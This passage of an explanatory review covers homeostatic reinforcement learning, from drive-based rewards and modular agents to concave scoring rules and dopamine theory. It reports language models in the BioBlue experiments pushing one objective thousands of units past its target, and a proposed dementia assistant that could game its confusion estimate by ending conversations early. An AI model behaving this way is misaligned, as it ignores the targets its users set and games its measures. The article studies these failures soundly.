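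Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current policy controls the animal in ten parallel simulations, which together produce up to 300,000 steps of experience. A second network estimates the value of each state, and comparing its estimates with what happened shows which actions turned out better than expected. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes those actions more likely, but limits how far the policy can move in one round. It passes over the data 30 times before the next round starts with the updated policy. The team ran 500 rounds, or up to 150 million steps, about 87 days of the animal's life.

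Yoshida and colleagues point out in their review that the walking is a by-product, because an animal cannot raise its nutrient levels without reaching the food. They also list agents that learned from images and report that the method works on real robots, citing a 2024 study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi.

### Living on the wrong diet

The nutrition study tested whether such an agent behaves like an animal over long periods. Biologists have a standard experiment for this, in which they give an animal only one food, with the wrong balance of nutrients, and measure how much it eats. The animal has to overeat one nutrient, go short of the other, or settle somewhere in between. Locusts show three patterns. In one, the animal gets as close as the food allows to its usual intake of both nutrients. In another, its surplus of one nutrient equals its shortfall of the other. In the third, it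 regulates one nutrient and lets the other vary.

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward by changing only the animal's metabolism. The first pattern appeared when the body used up each nutrient separately, and the second when a surplus of one could make up for a lack of the other. For the third, they held one nutrient's level constant, which made the result almost certain because a level that never changes cannot affect the drive.

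In these tests, the networks no longer learned, and all twenty balls contained the same mixture whatever their colour. Animals with the separate metabolism did badly on mixtures that were mostly red. When they ran short of blue, they kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, and took in far too much red. The margin for error was small. On a diet that is four-fifths red, an animal starting at its setpoint must eat at least 10 balls during the nearly seven-minute test to avoid dying from a lack of blue, but it dies from too much red if it eats more than 27. The interoceptive inputs registered the growing surplus, but the policy had learned to rely on colour and could no longer change. Yoshida and colleagues suggest letting agents continue to learn in new situations. The reported averages include only the animals that survived, so they understate how badly the policy could fail.

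The team also varied how much each nutrient counted in the drive, from equal weights to a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of blue. As the ratio rose, the red level strayed further from its setpoint, and the animals came closer to ignoring red. On some diets, at least half the animals died, and the team left those results out. A designer can thus set an agent's long-term priorities with a single ratio, but the body still needs the nutrient that gets less weight.

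### Rewarding the change, the level or survival

A designer could encourage balance by rewarding reductions in the drive, penalising the drive at every step, or giving a fixed bonus for every step the agent stays alive. The table compares the three for an animal from the nutrition study that is half a unit short of red and has enough blue. It leaves out the factor of 100 and the cost C.

| Reward | A step without food | A step with a red ball | What death does |
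|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction: D(before) − D(after) | −0.00015 | 0.09 | Leaves the animal with the cost of its final rise in drive |
| Negative drive: −D(after) | −0.25 | −0.16 | Ends the penalties |
| Survival bonus: 1 per step | 1 | 1 | Ends the bonuses |

With drive reduction as the reward, the meal stands out immediately because its reward is 600 times the size of the penalty for an ordinary step. With the negative drive as the reward, the meal makes the same difference of 0.09, but against a large running penalty. Most of its benefit comes as slightly smaller penalties over many later steps, and the value network has to learn to predict those penalties before it can credit the meal correctly. If the agent runs forever, the best policy is the same under both rewards, and they differ only in how easily the agent learns it.

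Death is a bigger problem for the negative drive. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalties for living indefinitely with a half-unit deficit add up to 25, while dying stops the penalties. An animal that cannot find food may therefore learn to die sooner, unless the designer adds a penalty for death. Drive reduction largely avoids this because dying gives the same return as staying at the final deviation forever, and this animal dies at the edge of its range, where the drive is high.

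A survival bonus rewards eating and not eating equally until death is close. The animal in the table has about 3,300 steps left, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a death that far away counts for almost nothing. The animal could learn from the bonus to eat early only if the discount factor were much closer to 1. But every level inside the limits is equally good, so the agent's level can vary freely between them, as it can within one of Cannon's ranges.

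Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, mention a related approach by Yoshida, which maximises the probability of surviving several steps ahead. They also report that his group found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostasis. This is unsurprising, since the animal earns that reward however much it has already eaten.

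### Learning how the body works

Unlike the quadruped's network, the continuous-time agents of Laurencon and colleagues learn to predict what their bodies will do next. They also work with the level of the drive instead of its changes. The 2021 agent moves around a flat, closed world with four resources, whose fixed locations it has to discover. It can walk, run, turn, eat or sleep. Moving tires its muscles, and going without sleep builds up a second kind of fatigue, so it may lose the ability to run, then to walk, until it can only sleep. It senses how far each internal variable is from its setpoint, but not the variable's level or the setpoint itself, much as a person can feel hungry without knowing their blood sugar.

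One neural network learns to predict how each action will change the agent's body and surroundings. Another estimates J, the total discounted drive still to come. For each available action, the agent adds up two quantities and picks the action with the lowest sum:

(drive just after the action) + (rate at which the action changes J)

Eating a nearby snack lowers the first quantity. Setting off towards distant water lowers the second, even though the agent gets thirstier on the way. Occasionally the agent takes a random action instead. After every step, it corrects the first network using the error in its prediction, and the second using the mismatch between its estimate of J and the drive it just experienced. Laurencon and colleagues chose this method over Q-learning, a common algorithm that learns a separate value for each action, because Q-learning becomes unreliable when time steps are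 very short. A single brief action then hardly affects the return, so the values of different actions are nearly the same.

To see what the agent had learned, the researchers mapped J across the world for an agent that was short of one resource but had enough of the others. J was lowest near the missing resource, so the agent had connected each need with a place. The map does not show how steady the agent kept its internal levels.

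The 2024 version comes closer to answering that. Its agent had to find two resources and keep its internal levels of them near setpoints of 1 and 2. Early in training both levels fell below zero, which no animal could survive, but the simulation continued. The first level came near its setpoint within 6,000 iterations and the second within 8,000, and by 14,000 the agent was walking straight to whichever resource it needed. Laurencon and colleagues give no average deviation and no comparison with another algorithm, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how well. They also warn that the method may fail to converge when there are many internal variables.

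### A separate learner for each need

One response to that difficulty is to divide the problem up. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single learner that handled four needs with a modular agent that had a separate learner for each. Both agents learned on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Each agent could see only the squares next to it and its own four internal levels, which started at 0.5, had setpoints of 5, and fell by 0.004 per step. Each had one lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn.

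The single learner's reward was the reduction in a drive that combined all four needs. In the modular agent, every learner saw the same information but received a reward only for its own need. Each learner gave a value to the four possible moves, and the agent added these up and took the move with the highest total. A food learner's strong preference for going right could therefore outweigh a water learner's slight preference for going left. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used a discount factor of 0.5. The team chose that discount factor because the single learner did best with it, so the choice did not favour the modular agent.

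The single learner and the modular agent differed most in how much exploration they needed. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to take random actions at first, or it may settle for the first tolerable behaviour it finds. Dulberg and colleagues had their agents start with entirely random actions, then reduced the share to 1 per cent over a period of between 1 and 10,000 steps. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners even when the period was one step.

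They suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore for the others. When the agent is short of water, the water learner has the most influence and steers the agent to water. On the way, the food learner gets information about places it would not have steered the agent to. Once the water level is high enough, another need takes over. Reducing the randomness in a modular agent's actions would therefore not necessarily keep it in familiar places, because its exploration comes from its needs.

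In a second experiment, halfway through training, the team fixed one internal level at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner's other levels were disrupted and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues attribute this result to the modular design, but the reward formula may explain much of it. The single learner's drive has the exponents n = 4 and m = 2, so one large deviation shrinks the rewards for correcting every other need. With one level stuck 15 units above its setpoint, correcting a one-unit deviation in another need brings a reward of about 0.002, compared with 1 if all the other needs were satisfied. Each of the modular agent's learners computed its reward from a single need, so the stuck level did not affect the other three rewards. A fairer test would compare the modular agent with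 a single learner whose drives add up, as in the nutrition study.

The same researchers extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023). Across various simulated environments, modular agents again explored without imposed randomness and coped better when the world changed. They also still maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs grew, which the researchers attribute partly to the exploration and partly to each learner needing to represent less. However, adding up the learners' preferences is a crude way to settle conflicts, and the researchers suggested in their 2022 paper that another learning agent might settle them better by adjusting how much each need counts.

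### Agents that also have a job

The simulated agents described in detail here regulate two to four variables with fixed setpoints. They learn in small arenas and grids, where the main difficulty is finding supplies and choosing between them. They are far smaller than the AI systems people use, and they also have no work to do. Unlike the sweeping robot, which has to weigh its battery against a dirty floor, they only weigh their needs against each other. Their success shows that a drive can teach an agent to look after itself, but gives little indication of how it would behave when looking after itself interfered with a task.

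Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a design for agents in that position, such as assistants for people with dementia. Its reward combines the task with a penalty for poor internal balance:

r = r(task) − λc

The cost c rises when internal variables such as energy, heat or strain on the motors leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets the weight of this cost. This is a negative drive with ranges instead of setpoints. A second module predicts threats to the internal variables and makes the agent more cautious before anything goes wrong. Candia-Rivera compares this to a gut feeling. A third module encourages actions that teach the agent about its surroundings and its own internal workings when conditions are safe.

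Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the internal penalty from the task reward may prevent task success from offsetting severe internal instability, but subtraction cannot guarantee this. If λ is 1 and the task reward is 10, the agent still receives a positive total reward whenever the internal penalty is below 10. Candia-Rivera also proposes hard limits that take priority over exploration, which could provide the guarantee. But the formula for combining the framework's three modules is another weighted sum, so the limits hold only if the homeostatic weight rises far enough when the agent is close to breaking them.

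In the dementia example, the internal variables include an estimate of how confused the user is. If the assistant predicts that confusion will rise, it slows down, simplifies its instructions or puts the task off. It could also keep the estimate low by ending conversations early, and Candia-Rivera lists premature disengagement among the risks.

The paper reports no experiments and describes the proposal as "conceptual and architectural rather than fully validated empirically". It proposes testing the design by disturbing the agents and changing their environment, then comparing the full design with versions that have only one or two of the modules. Candia-Rivera predicts that the benefit of the full design will exceed the sum of its modules' separate benefits.

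## Balancing several drives at once

An agent with several needs still takes one action at a time, so its design has to combine the needs into a single score. Designers usually multiply each objective by a weight and add the results, as Candia-Rivera's framework does with its modules. The modular agents of Dulberg and colleagues also add, but each learner first computes its reward from a curved drive. The curve matters because, even with the same needs and weights, the choice of rule can determine whether an agent divides its effort among its needs or ignores one completely.

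### Ten units of energy for two needs

Suppose the sweeping robot comes back from a shift 8 units short of charge, with its motor 8 units too hot. The dock can supply 10 units of energy before the next shift. Each unit either raises the charge by one or runs a fan that cools the motor by one. Meeting both needs would take 16 units, so the robot has to choose. The designer thinks charge is slightly more important and gives it a weight of 1.1 and cooling a weight of 1.

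If x is the energy spent on charging and y the energy spent on cooling, three possible scores are:

- linear sum: 1.1x + y
- squared deviations: −1.1(8 − x)² − (8 − y)²
- logarithmic sum: 1.1 ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y)

| Charging and cooling | Linear sum | Squared deviations | Logarithmic sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 11.0 | −68.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 and 2 | 10.8 | −36.0 | 3.52 |
| 5 and 5 | 10.5 | −18.9 | 3.76 |
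| 0 and 10 | 10.0 | −74.4 | 2.40 |
| Best split | 10 and 0 | 5.1 and 4.9 | 5.3 and 4.7 |

Under the linear sum, a unit of charge always adds 1.1 and a unit of cooling always adds 1, however hot the motor is. This 10 per cent difference is enough to make the robot put everything into the battery, which economists call a *corner solution*. The robot overcharges the battery by two units and starts the next shift with its motor as hot as before. With equal weights, every split would score 10, so the robot could neglect either need without lowering its score.

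That difference barely affects the other two rules. With squared deviations, the next bit of energy counts for more if it goes to the need that is further from its target, so the two deviations end up nearly equal. With logarithms, it counts for more if it goes to the need that has received less. Both are forms of *concave aggregation*, in which each further gain in one objective counts for less than the last.

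Balance and boundedness are separate properties, though. If the dock could supply 20 units, the robot with squared deviations would use 16 and leave the rest. The robot with the logarithmic sum would use all 20, split at about 10.5 and 9.5, because its sum keeps rising with every unit. Plain distance from the target gives the robot a stopping point but doesn't balance the two needs. With ten units available, the best split is 8 and 2, which fills the battery and leaves the motor six units too hot.

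*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) matches each of the two curves to a different kind of goal. Homeostatic penalties suit needs such as food and water, where an excess does harm. Diminishing returns suit goals with no natural limit, such as business performance. Many useful agents would have goals of both kinds, so the designer would also have to decide how the two curves trade off against each other.

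Squaring the deviations does not guarantee balance either. Suppose somebody enters the wrong target temperature for the motor, and the robot registers 40 units of excess heat instead of 8. The fan then gets all ten units of the budget, and the battery gets nothing. Because the squared penalty can grow without limit, one badly chosen target can send the whole budget to one drive.

### Soft maximin

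The *maximin* rule scores each action by the objective it serves worst, then picks the action with the highest score. It treats an agent's objectives like goods that are useless without each other, such as left and right shoes. A hundred left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair, so it makes sense to score a pile of shoes by the number of the scarcer kind.

Maximin protects every objective, but it can stop an agent from doing anything. With dozens of objectives, almost any action makes at least one of them slightly worse, so doing nothing looks best. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, call this "decision paralysis" and propose a compromise between maximin and simply adding the objectives together.

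In their method, the agent learns a separate value for each objective. When it compares actions, it multiplies each value by a scaling factor, passes the result through a curve and adds up the outputs. The most successful of their curves has a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses. With a scaling factor of 1, it is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 3 in one objective adds about 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. To make up for a loss of 1, the agent needs a gain of about 4.6 in another objective. For a loss of 2 it needs about 590, and for a loss of 3, more than 190 million. With this curve, the agent can freely trade small losses for gains elsewhere, but in practice it can't accept large ones. An action that changes nothing scores zero, so the agent can always compare its options with leaving things alone.

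Another of their curves is closer to the homeostatic agents described so far. It counts task performance linearly and subtracts the square of any deviation from a target, so it is the sweeping reward minus a drive. At equal scales, a deviation of 3 cancels 9 units of performance gain, and a deviation of 10 cancels 100. The penalty rises steeply, but a large enough task reward can still outweigh it.

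Smith and colleagues tested four curves in small grid environments that other researchers had designed for studying side effects. Each environment has a task reward and a penalty for damage. In one, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it carries two at once. In another, the agent can go through doors and leave them open, close them on the way, or walk around. These routes take six, eight and ten moves respectively, and the designers want the agent to close the doors. Smith and colleagues compared the curves with a thresholded rule, which first reduces the damage to an acceptable level and only then pursues the task. The rule's drawback is that somebody has to choose the threshold in advance.

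They ran every environment with the original rewards, then with either the task reward or the penalty multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. Agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well under all the rules, so the rules differed in the mistakes agents made while learning. The log-and-exponential curve did well across the widest range of conditions. When the task reward for delivering breakable bottles was a hundred times larger, it scored 5.4, against 2.0 for the threshold and −16.3 for a purely exponential curve, which hardly rises for gains above 1.

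The same curve performed less well when the penalty changed. With the bottle penalty a hundred times larger, the curve scored −4.3, while the threshold scored −0.2. Exponentials are very sensitive to scale, and Smith and colleagues had designed theirs for inputs between about −3 and 3.

In one of their environments, the agent has to move a box out of its way and can push it into a corner, where it stays stuck for good. Three of the five rules scored around 11 at the original scale, but all five scored around −15 when the penalty was cut to a tenth or a hundredth. A concave rule can keep an objective from being outweighed by the others, but it still depends on someone choosing sensible scales. If a serious harm enters the sum as a tiny number, it will have little effect on the total.

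Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask a person for help, instead of becoming paralysed, when the curved rule vetoes an action that the plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan. They did not test the idea, and their agents had little opportunity to become paralysed because each environment had only two objectives. None of the four environments involves regulating an internal variable.

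### Eight small worlds

Pihlakas, who also argues more generally for homeostatic goals, built a set of benchmarks in which agents move around a five-by-five grid. Their inputs include their internal levels of food and water, and each level can vary within a range without penalty. Joel Pyykkö co-authored the first versions in 2024, and the November 2025 revision has Pihlakas as sole author.

The learning agents used three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. Each agent trained from scratch for about a million steps per environment and was then tested on new layouts, and Pihlakas repeated this 100 times. Pihlakas compared them with an agent that moves at random, an agent that follows handwritten rules, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The table gives average scores (higher is better) and shows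 only the best trained network for each environment.

| Environment | Rewarded | Penalised | Random | Best trained network | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger tiles | Eating | Stepping on a dangerous tile | −1.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Predators | Eating | Contact with roaming predators | −3.8 | 19.2 | −67.3 | 18.2 |
| Food homeostasis | Eating | Too little or too much food | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
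| Food sustainability | Eating | Nothing directly, but food regrows slowly if little is left | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Food and drink | Eating, drinking | Too little or too much of either | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food, drink and gold | Eating, drinking, collecting gold | The same | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | The same, plus silver | The same | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
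| Food sharing | Eating, letting another agent eat | Hunger, movement | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

DQN learned to avoid the dangers almost perfectly. But when too much food was as bad as too little, every trained network scored about as badly as random movement, while a few lines of handwritten rules scored above zero. Testing the networks on new layouts explains only a little of this failure. When Pihlakas trained and tested them on the same layout, the best score for food homeostasis rose to −72.9, still far below that of the handwritten rules.

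The published totals combine the penalties for hunger and for excess, so these scores don't prove that the agents overate. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and twice that, −185.50, with two. Two of the three A2C networks got the same pair of scores on fixed layouts. These agents seem to have failed in the same way at nearly every step, but the totals can't be used to tell whether they ate too little or too much. The GPT-4o mini figures also come from only one practice episode and one test episode per environment.

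Reinforcement learning agents can learn homeostasis, as the simulated quadruped and the modular grid agents both did. Pihlakas's agents may have done worse because they received a penalty for being outside a range, which is harder to learn from than the reward the other agents received for each reduction in a drive. The quadruped also had up to 150 times as much practice, which may explain some of the difference. An experiment that changed only the form of the reward could separate these explanations.

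The random agent had the best food sustainability score, ahead of even the handwritten agent, because it took a while to find its first food and the food spread across the map in the meantime. The handwritten agent follows rules for eating and for regulating its food level, but they take too little account of regrowth. An agent with a limited appetite can therefore still use up its supply too fast, so if the supply matters, preserving it has to be an objective too.

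Pihlakas expects the concave, multi-objective scoring of these benchmarks to prevent agents from gaming them. This is too optimistic as a general principle, because concavity limits how much an agent gains by pushing one measure to an extreme but does not make the measure correct.

Average scores can also hide rare but severe failures. Pihlakas mentions experiments in which DQN performed notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. That failure rate would be too high for a machine that has to run for years.

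### Two language models and their potatoes

A language model that controls something over many steps needs no special reward formula to face the same problem. Somebody can simply describe several targets in the prompt. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, revised in February 2026, tested whether such a model would keep to them. They removed the map and the walking, and left only numbers in text. At each step the model reads its current levels and rewards, and replies with how much to harvest or consume. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model also from 2024, for 10 trials of 100 steps in each of four environments:

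- *Sustainability*: harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more remain, and keep the harvest steady.
- *One homeostatic need*: keep an internal level near its target by eating, while random changes push it up and down.
- *Two homeostatic needs*: do the same for two independent levels, with unlimited supplies of both resources.
- *Two open-ended goals*: divide up to ten units of harvest per step between two goals with diminishing returns.

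Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both largely succeeded with one need. They corrected shortages, and when a random change pushed the level too high, they waited for it to fall. Results on sustainability were mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too greedily, though it didn't wipe out the crop. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20 and then took too little, in one trial repeating a harvest of two, three and four potatoes.

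With two needs, both models sometimes pushed one far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini regulated both levels well for about 40 steps. It then began consuming the second resource even though its level was already too high, and finished 227 above the target of 100. In the most extreme trial, it took 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by five with only minor interruptions. By step 99 it was taking 325 units at once, and the level was 10,984 above its target.

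The model kept the first need under control in that trial. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, this need was never more than ten points from its target, and when it was six points short at step 100, the model consumed exactly six. Whatever had gone wrong, the model could still read a level, compare it with a target and choose the right correction for one of its two needs.

In a third trial, GPT-4o mini partly recovered. The second level was 48 above target at step 62, and the model mostly avoided adding to it until the excess fell to 31. Then it began to consume five units at almost every step, and the excess grew to 131 by the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a milder problem in one trial, where for long stretches it consumed either zero or seven units.

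*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, reports that models usually do not recover after such a change. This is partly because of the environment. The models cannot consume a negative amount, so they can only wait for random changes of a few points per step to reduce an excess. A level 300 above target would not come down within the trial whatever the model did. But the environment does not explain why the models kept eating, which made the reward worse each time.

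The fourth environment resembles the example of the robot with ten units of energy. In one trial without any hint about balance, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The two totals always add up to 1,230 if the model uses its full allowance, so a linear sum would give this result the same score as an even split. Under a logarithmic sum, one more unit for the neglected goal would have added about seven times as much as one more unit for the favoured goal. Stating explicitly in the prompt that balance is rewarded improved performance notably, but GPT-4o mini still ended one such trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

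It is unclear how often any of this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose print selected stretches of failed trials and give no aggregate failure rates, although the raw logs are public. According to the post, runs fail at different steps and in favour of different objectives, so averaging them would hide the failures. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but the failed trials could still be counted, which would take a few minutes with ten trials per condition.

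The two models were also small ones from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication on the far more capable models of 2026. The results show that language models can fail in this way, but it is unclear whether current ones do.

### Runaway optimisation or lost context?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give three reasons for interpreting the failures as "runaway optimisation" rather than as models losing track of a long, dull conversation. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was far from full. The models had also understood the task, since they performed it well at first. Finally, their failures followed recognisable patterns, such as pursuing one objective and abandoning the other, whereas confusion should have produced more random behaviour.

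The models had little to remember, since each new message contained the current levels and the best action depended only on those. The post also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between a model's breakdowns and when its context window filled up.

The reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the models ran out of memory, but it does not show that they were optimising anything. An optimiser responds to its reward, and these models carried on while their reward steadily worsened. If they had switched to maximising consumption, they should have done so for both needs, since both resources were unlimited and taking one did not reduce the other. A model that regulates one level to within a few points while sending the other past 10,000 does not behave like a maximiser of any simple total.

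Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses about the cause. One is self-imitation, in which the model continues the pattern of its own recent answers instead of returning to the instructions. Language models learn by predicting how text continues, and a long list of numbers tends to prompt more of the same.

The printed trials fit this explanation rather well. The runaway consumption of 15, 20, 25 and 30 units is an arithmetic sequence. In the fourth environment, GPT-4o mini moved from an even split to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on down to 0 and 10, where it stayed. Claude 3.5 Haiku did nearly the same in the other direction. A system that was counting would move one unit at a time and stop only at the limit of ten, while a maximiser with a linear objective would not need to move so gradually.

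Another suggestion is that models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, because maximising is the default assumption in reinforcement learning. So far this describes the failures more than it explains them, and it does not easily explain why one need stayed in balance.

The third possible explanation is that developers combine the rewards for several qualities with a linear sum during training, so a model may learn that excelling at one makes up for neglecting another. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a linear weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, and propose training with concave rewards instead. Linear rewards could account for the lopsided harvests in the fourth environment, where the goals compete for the same ten units. The explanation is less convincing for two independent needs, because even a linear sum of two homeostatic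 penalties is best when both levels are on target. There is also no evidence about how the two tested models' rewards were combined. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also mention the possibility that long repetition shifts a model's internal activity towards more erratic behaviour, somewhat as boredom or fatigue might in a person, though they warn against taking the comparison literally.

A later version of *BioBlue* proposes self-imitation as its main hypothesis for the runaway behaviour. The hypothesis does not explain why the behaviour appears only with several objectives, even though a model with one need produces an equally long list of numbers.

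A fairly simple experiment could narrow down the cause of these failures. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes showing the model only the latest state, without its earlier answers. If the failures disappear, the history was causing them, and shortening or clearing it would be a practical remedy. If the model still chooses to raise a level that is already 300 points too high, it cannot be imitating its earlier answers, and the comparison with a runaway optimiser becomes much harder to dismiss. The plan also includes a "Runaway Index" of how often and how early a model starts to maximise one objective against its instructions, which would supply the missing failure rates.

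For a designer, the cause matters less than the fact that a target in a prompt is only text. The quadruped's setpoints were part of the reward that shaped its policy, whereas GPT-4o mini had finished training before it was given the potato task. A short program that blocked any meal that would push the level above the target would have prevented the excess of 10,984. Such a program is easy to write when the target is a single known number, but much harder when the quantity to keep in bounds is something like a user's confusion.

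## Neuromodulators as controls on learning and choice

A drive determines what an agent gets reward for. A few numerical settings, which engineers usually choose by hand before training, control how fast the agent learns from that reward, how far ahead it plans and how often it tries something new. Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist at the Japanese research institute ATR, pointed out in an early statement of the problem that most learning robots of the time worked only in the laboratory, while even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without a supervisor. He suggested that brains use neuromodulators to adjust these settings as they learn. The neurons that release these chemicals sit in a few small areas deep in the brain, but their fibres spread so widely that each chemical could change a setting almost everywhere in the brain at once.

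### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave like the prediction error in a reinforcement learning program. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons in those experiments fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected.

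The formula is the one the sweeping robot uses:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice, with a reward of 1, follows a second later. The delay is short enough to set γ to 1. If the monkey currently values the light at 0.6, the juice produces an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the light rises from 0.6 to 0.64. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −0.6 and the value falls from 0.6 to 0.54. The table shows how the errors move from the juice to the light over training.

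| Value of the light | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Error if no juice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 (fully trained) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it. An animal that already knows one cue predicts food learns almost nothing about a second cue added alongside it, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. In an experiment described by Dudhabhate and Costa, Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the second cue. In other experiments, silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing reward.

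The body's needs also affect the signal. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which a cue came before an infusion of salt. In animals that were short of sodium during both training and testing, the signal responded to the cue, as usual. In animals that were short of sodium only during testing, it responded to the salt instead, as if they had never learned what the cue meant.

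To explain this, van Swieten and Bogacz multiply the whole prediction error by the need m, the gap between the setpoint and the current level, which gives δ = m(r − V). In their simulation, m is 2 for a depleted animal and 0.2 for one near balance, so the first infusion produces an error ten times larger in the depleted animal. Their learning rule multiplies by m a second time, which makes the first change in the estimate a hundred times larger. A robot using this rule would learn very little about where a new dock is if its battery was nearly full when it first drove past.

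### A spread of predictions, and the current disputes

An ordinary agent learns a single number for each state, the average return. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons may together represent the range of possible rewards, an idea called *distributional coding*. Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A neuron that gives the same weight to good and bad surprises settles on a prediction of 5. A neuron that weights good surprises three times as heavily settles at 7.5, where the weighted good surprise, 3 × (10 − 7.5), equals the bad one, 7.5 − 0. A neuron with the reverse weights settles at 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the neuron predicting 7.5 fires less and the one predicting 2.5 fires more.

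*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarizes findings by Dabney and colleagues that neurons switched from negative to positive errors at different reward sizes and weighted the two kinds of error differently. Neurons with more optimistic weights also switched at higher rewards, and the team could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. The findings did not explain why the weights differed. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, though it accounts for only some of the differences between neurons there. In artificial agents, learning the distribution improves performance. It could also help with safety, because an agent that knows the distribution can avoid an action with a good average reward but a small chance of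 disaster.

Dopamine responses also adapt to the range of rewards on offer. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes an experiment in which possible rewards came in pairs. The larger reward in each pair produced the same response, even though these larger rewards differed tenfold in size between pairs. An artificial agent that adapted in this way would learn as strongly when the stakes were trivial as when they were serious, so its designer would need to record the true size of the rewards separately.

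Other findings are harder to reconcile with the 1997 theory. Dopamine neurons differ in their genes, targets and activity, and many do not signal reward errors. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the reward error should then be zero. A small change to the value function can explain that rise, but Dudhabhate and Costa think no such change can explain why dopamine supports learning when there is no reward. In rival theories, dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, what caused a reward, or errors in predictions about things other than value. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* that dopamine supplies the right answer for supervised learning in some parts of the brain and signals reward errors in others.

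Dudhabhate and Costa expect neuroscientists to improve the theory significantly or abandon it. The prediction error would still work in software, but engineers would have less reason to cite the brain in support of a design.

### Doya's four settings

In 2002, Doya proposed that each of four neuromodulators corresponds to one quantity in a reinforcement learning algorithm. Two of the quantities appear in formulas already given. A third controls the randomness of choice in the *softmax* rule, which turns the estimated value Q(a) of each action into a probability:

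P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / sum of e^(βQ(b)) over all available actions b

| Chemical | Quantity | Where it enters | Turned up | Turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error δ | V(s) ← V(s) + αδ | The estimate rises | The estimate falls |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate α | V(s) ← V(s) + αδ | Faster learning, faster forgetting | Stable memory, slow adaptation |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature β | The softmax rule | More consistent choice of the best-looking action | More random choice |
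| Serotonin | Discount factor γ | δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) | Distant rewards count for more | Short-sighted choices |

*Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from OIST, the Okinawa institute where Doya now works, gives rules of thumb for these settings. With a learning rate of α, an agent averages over roughly its last 1/α experiences. Suppose the sweeping robot values a room at 6, and then somebody blocks the room, making it worth nothing. After ten visits, a robot with α at 0.1 still values the room at about 2.1. With α at 0.5, the estimate is almost zero, but this robot would also halve its estimate of a good room after one visit that happens to earn nothing.

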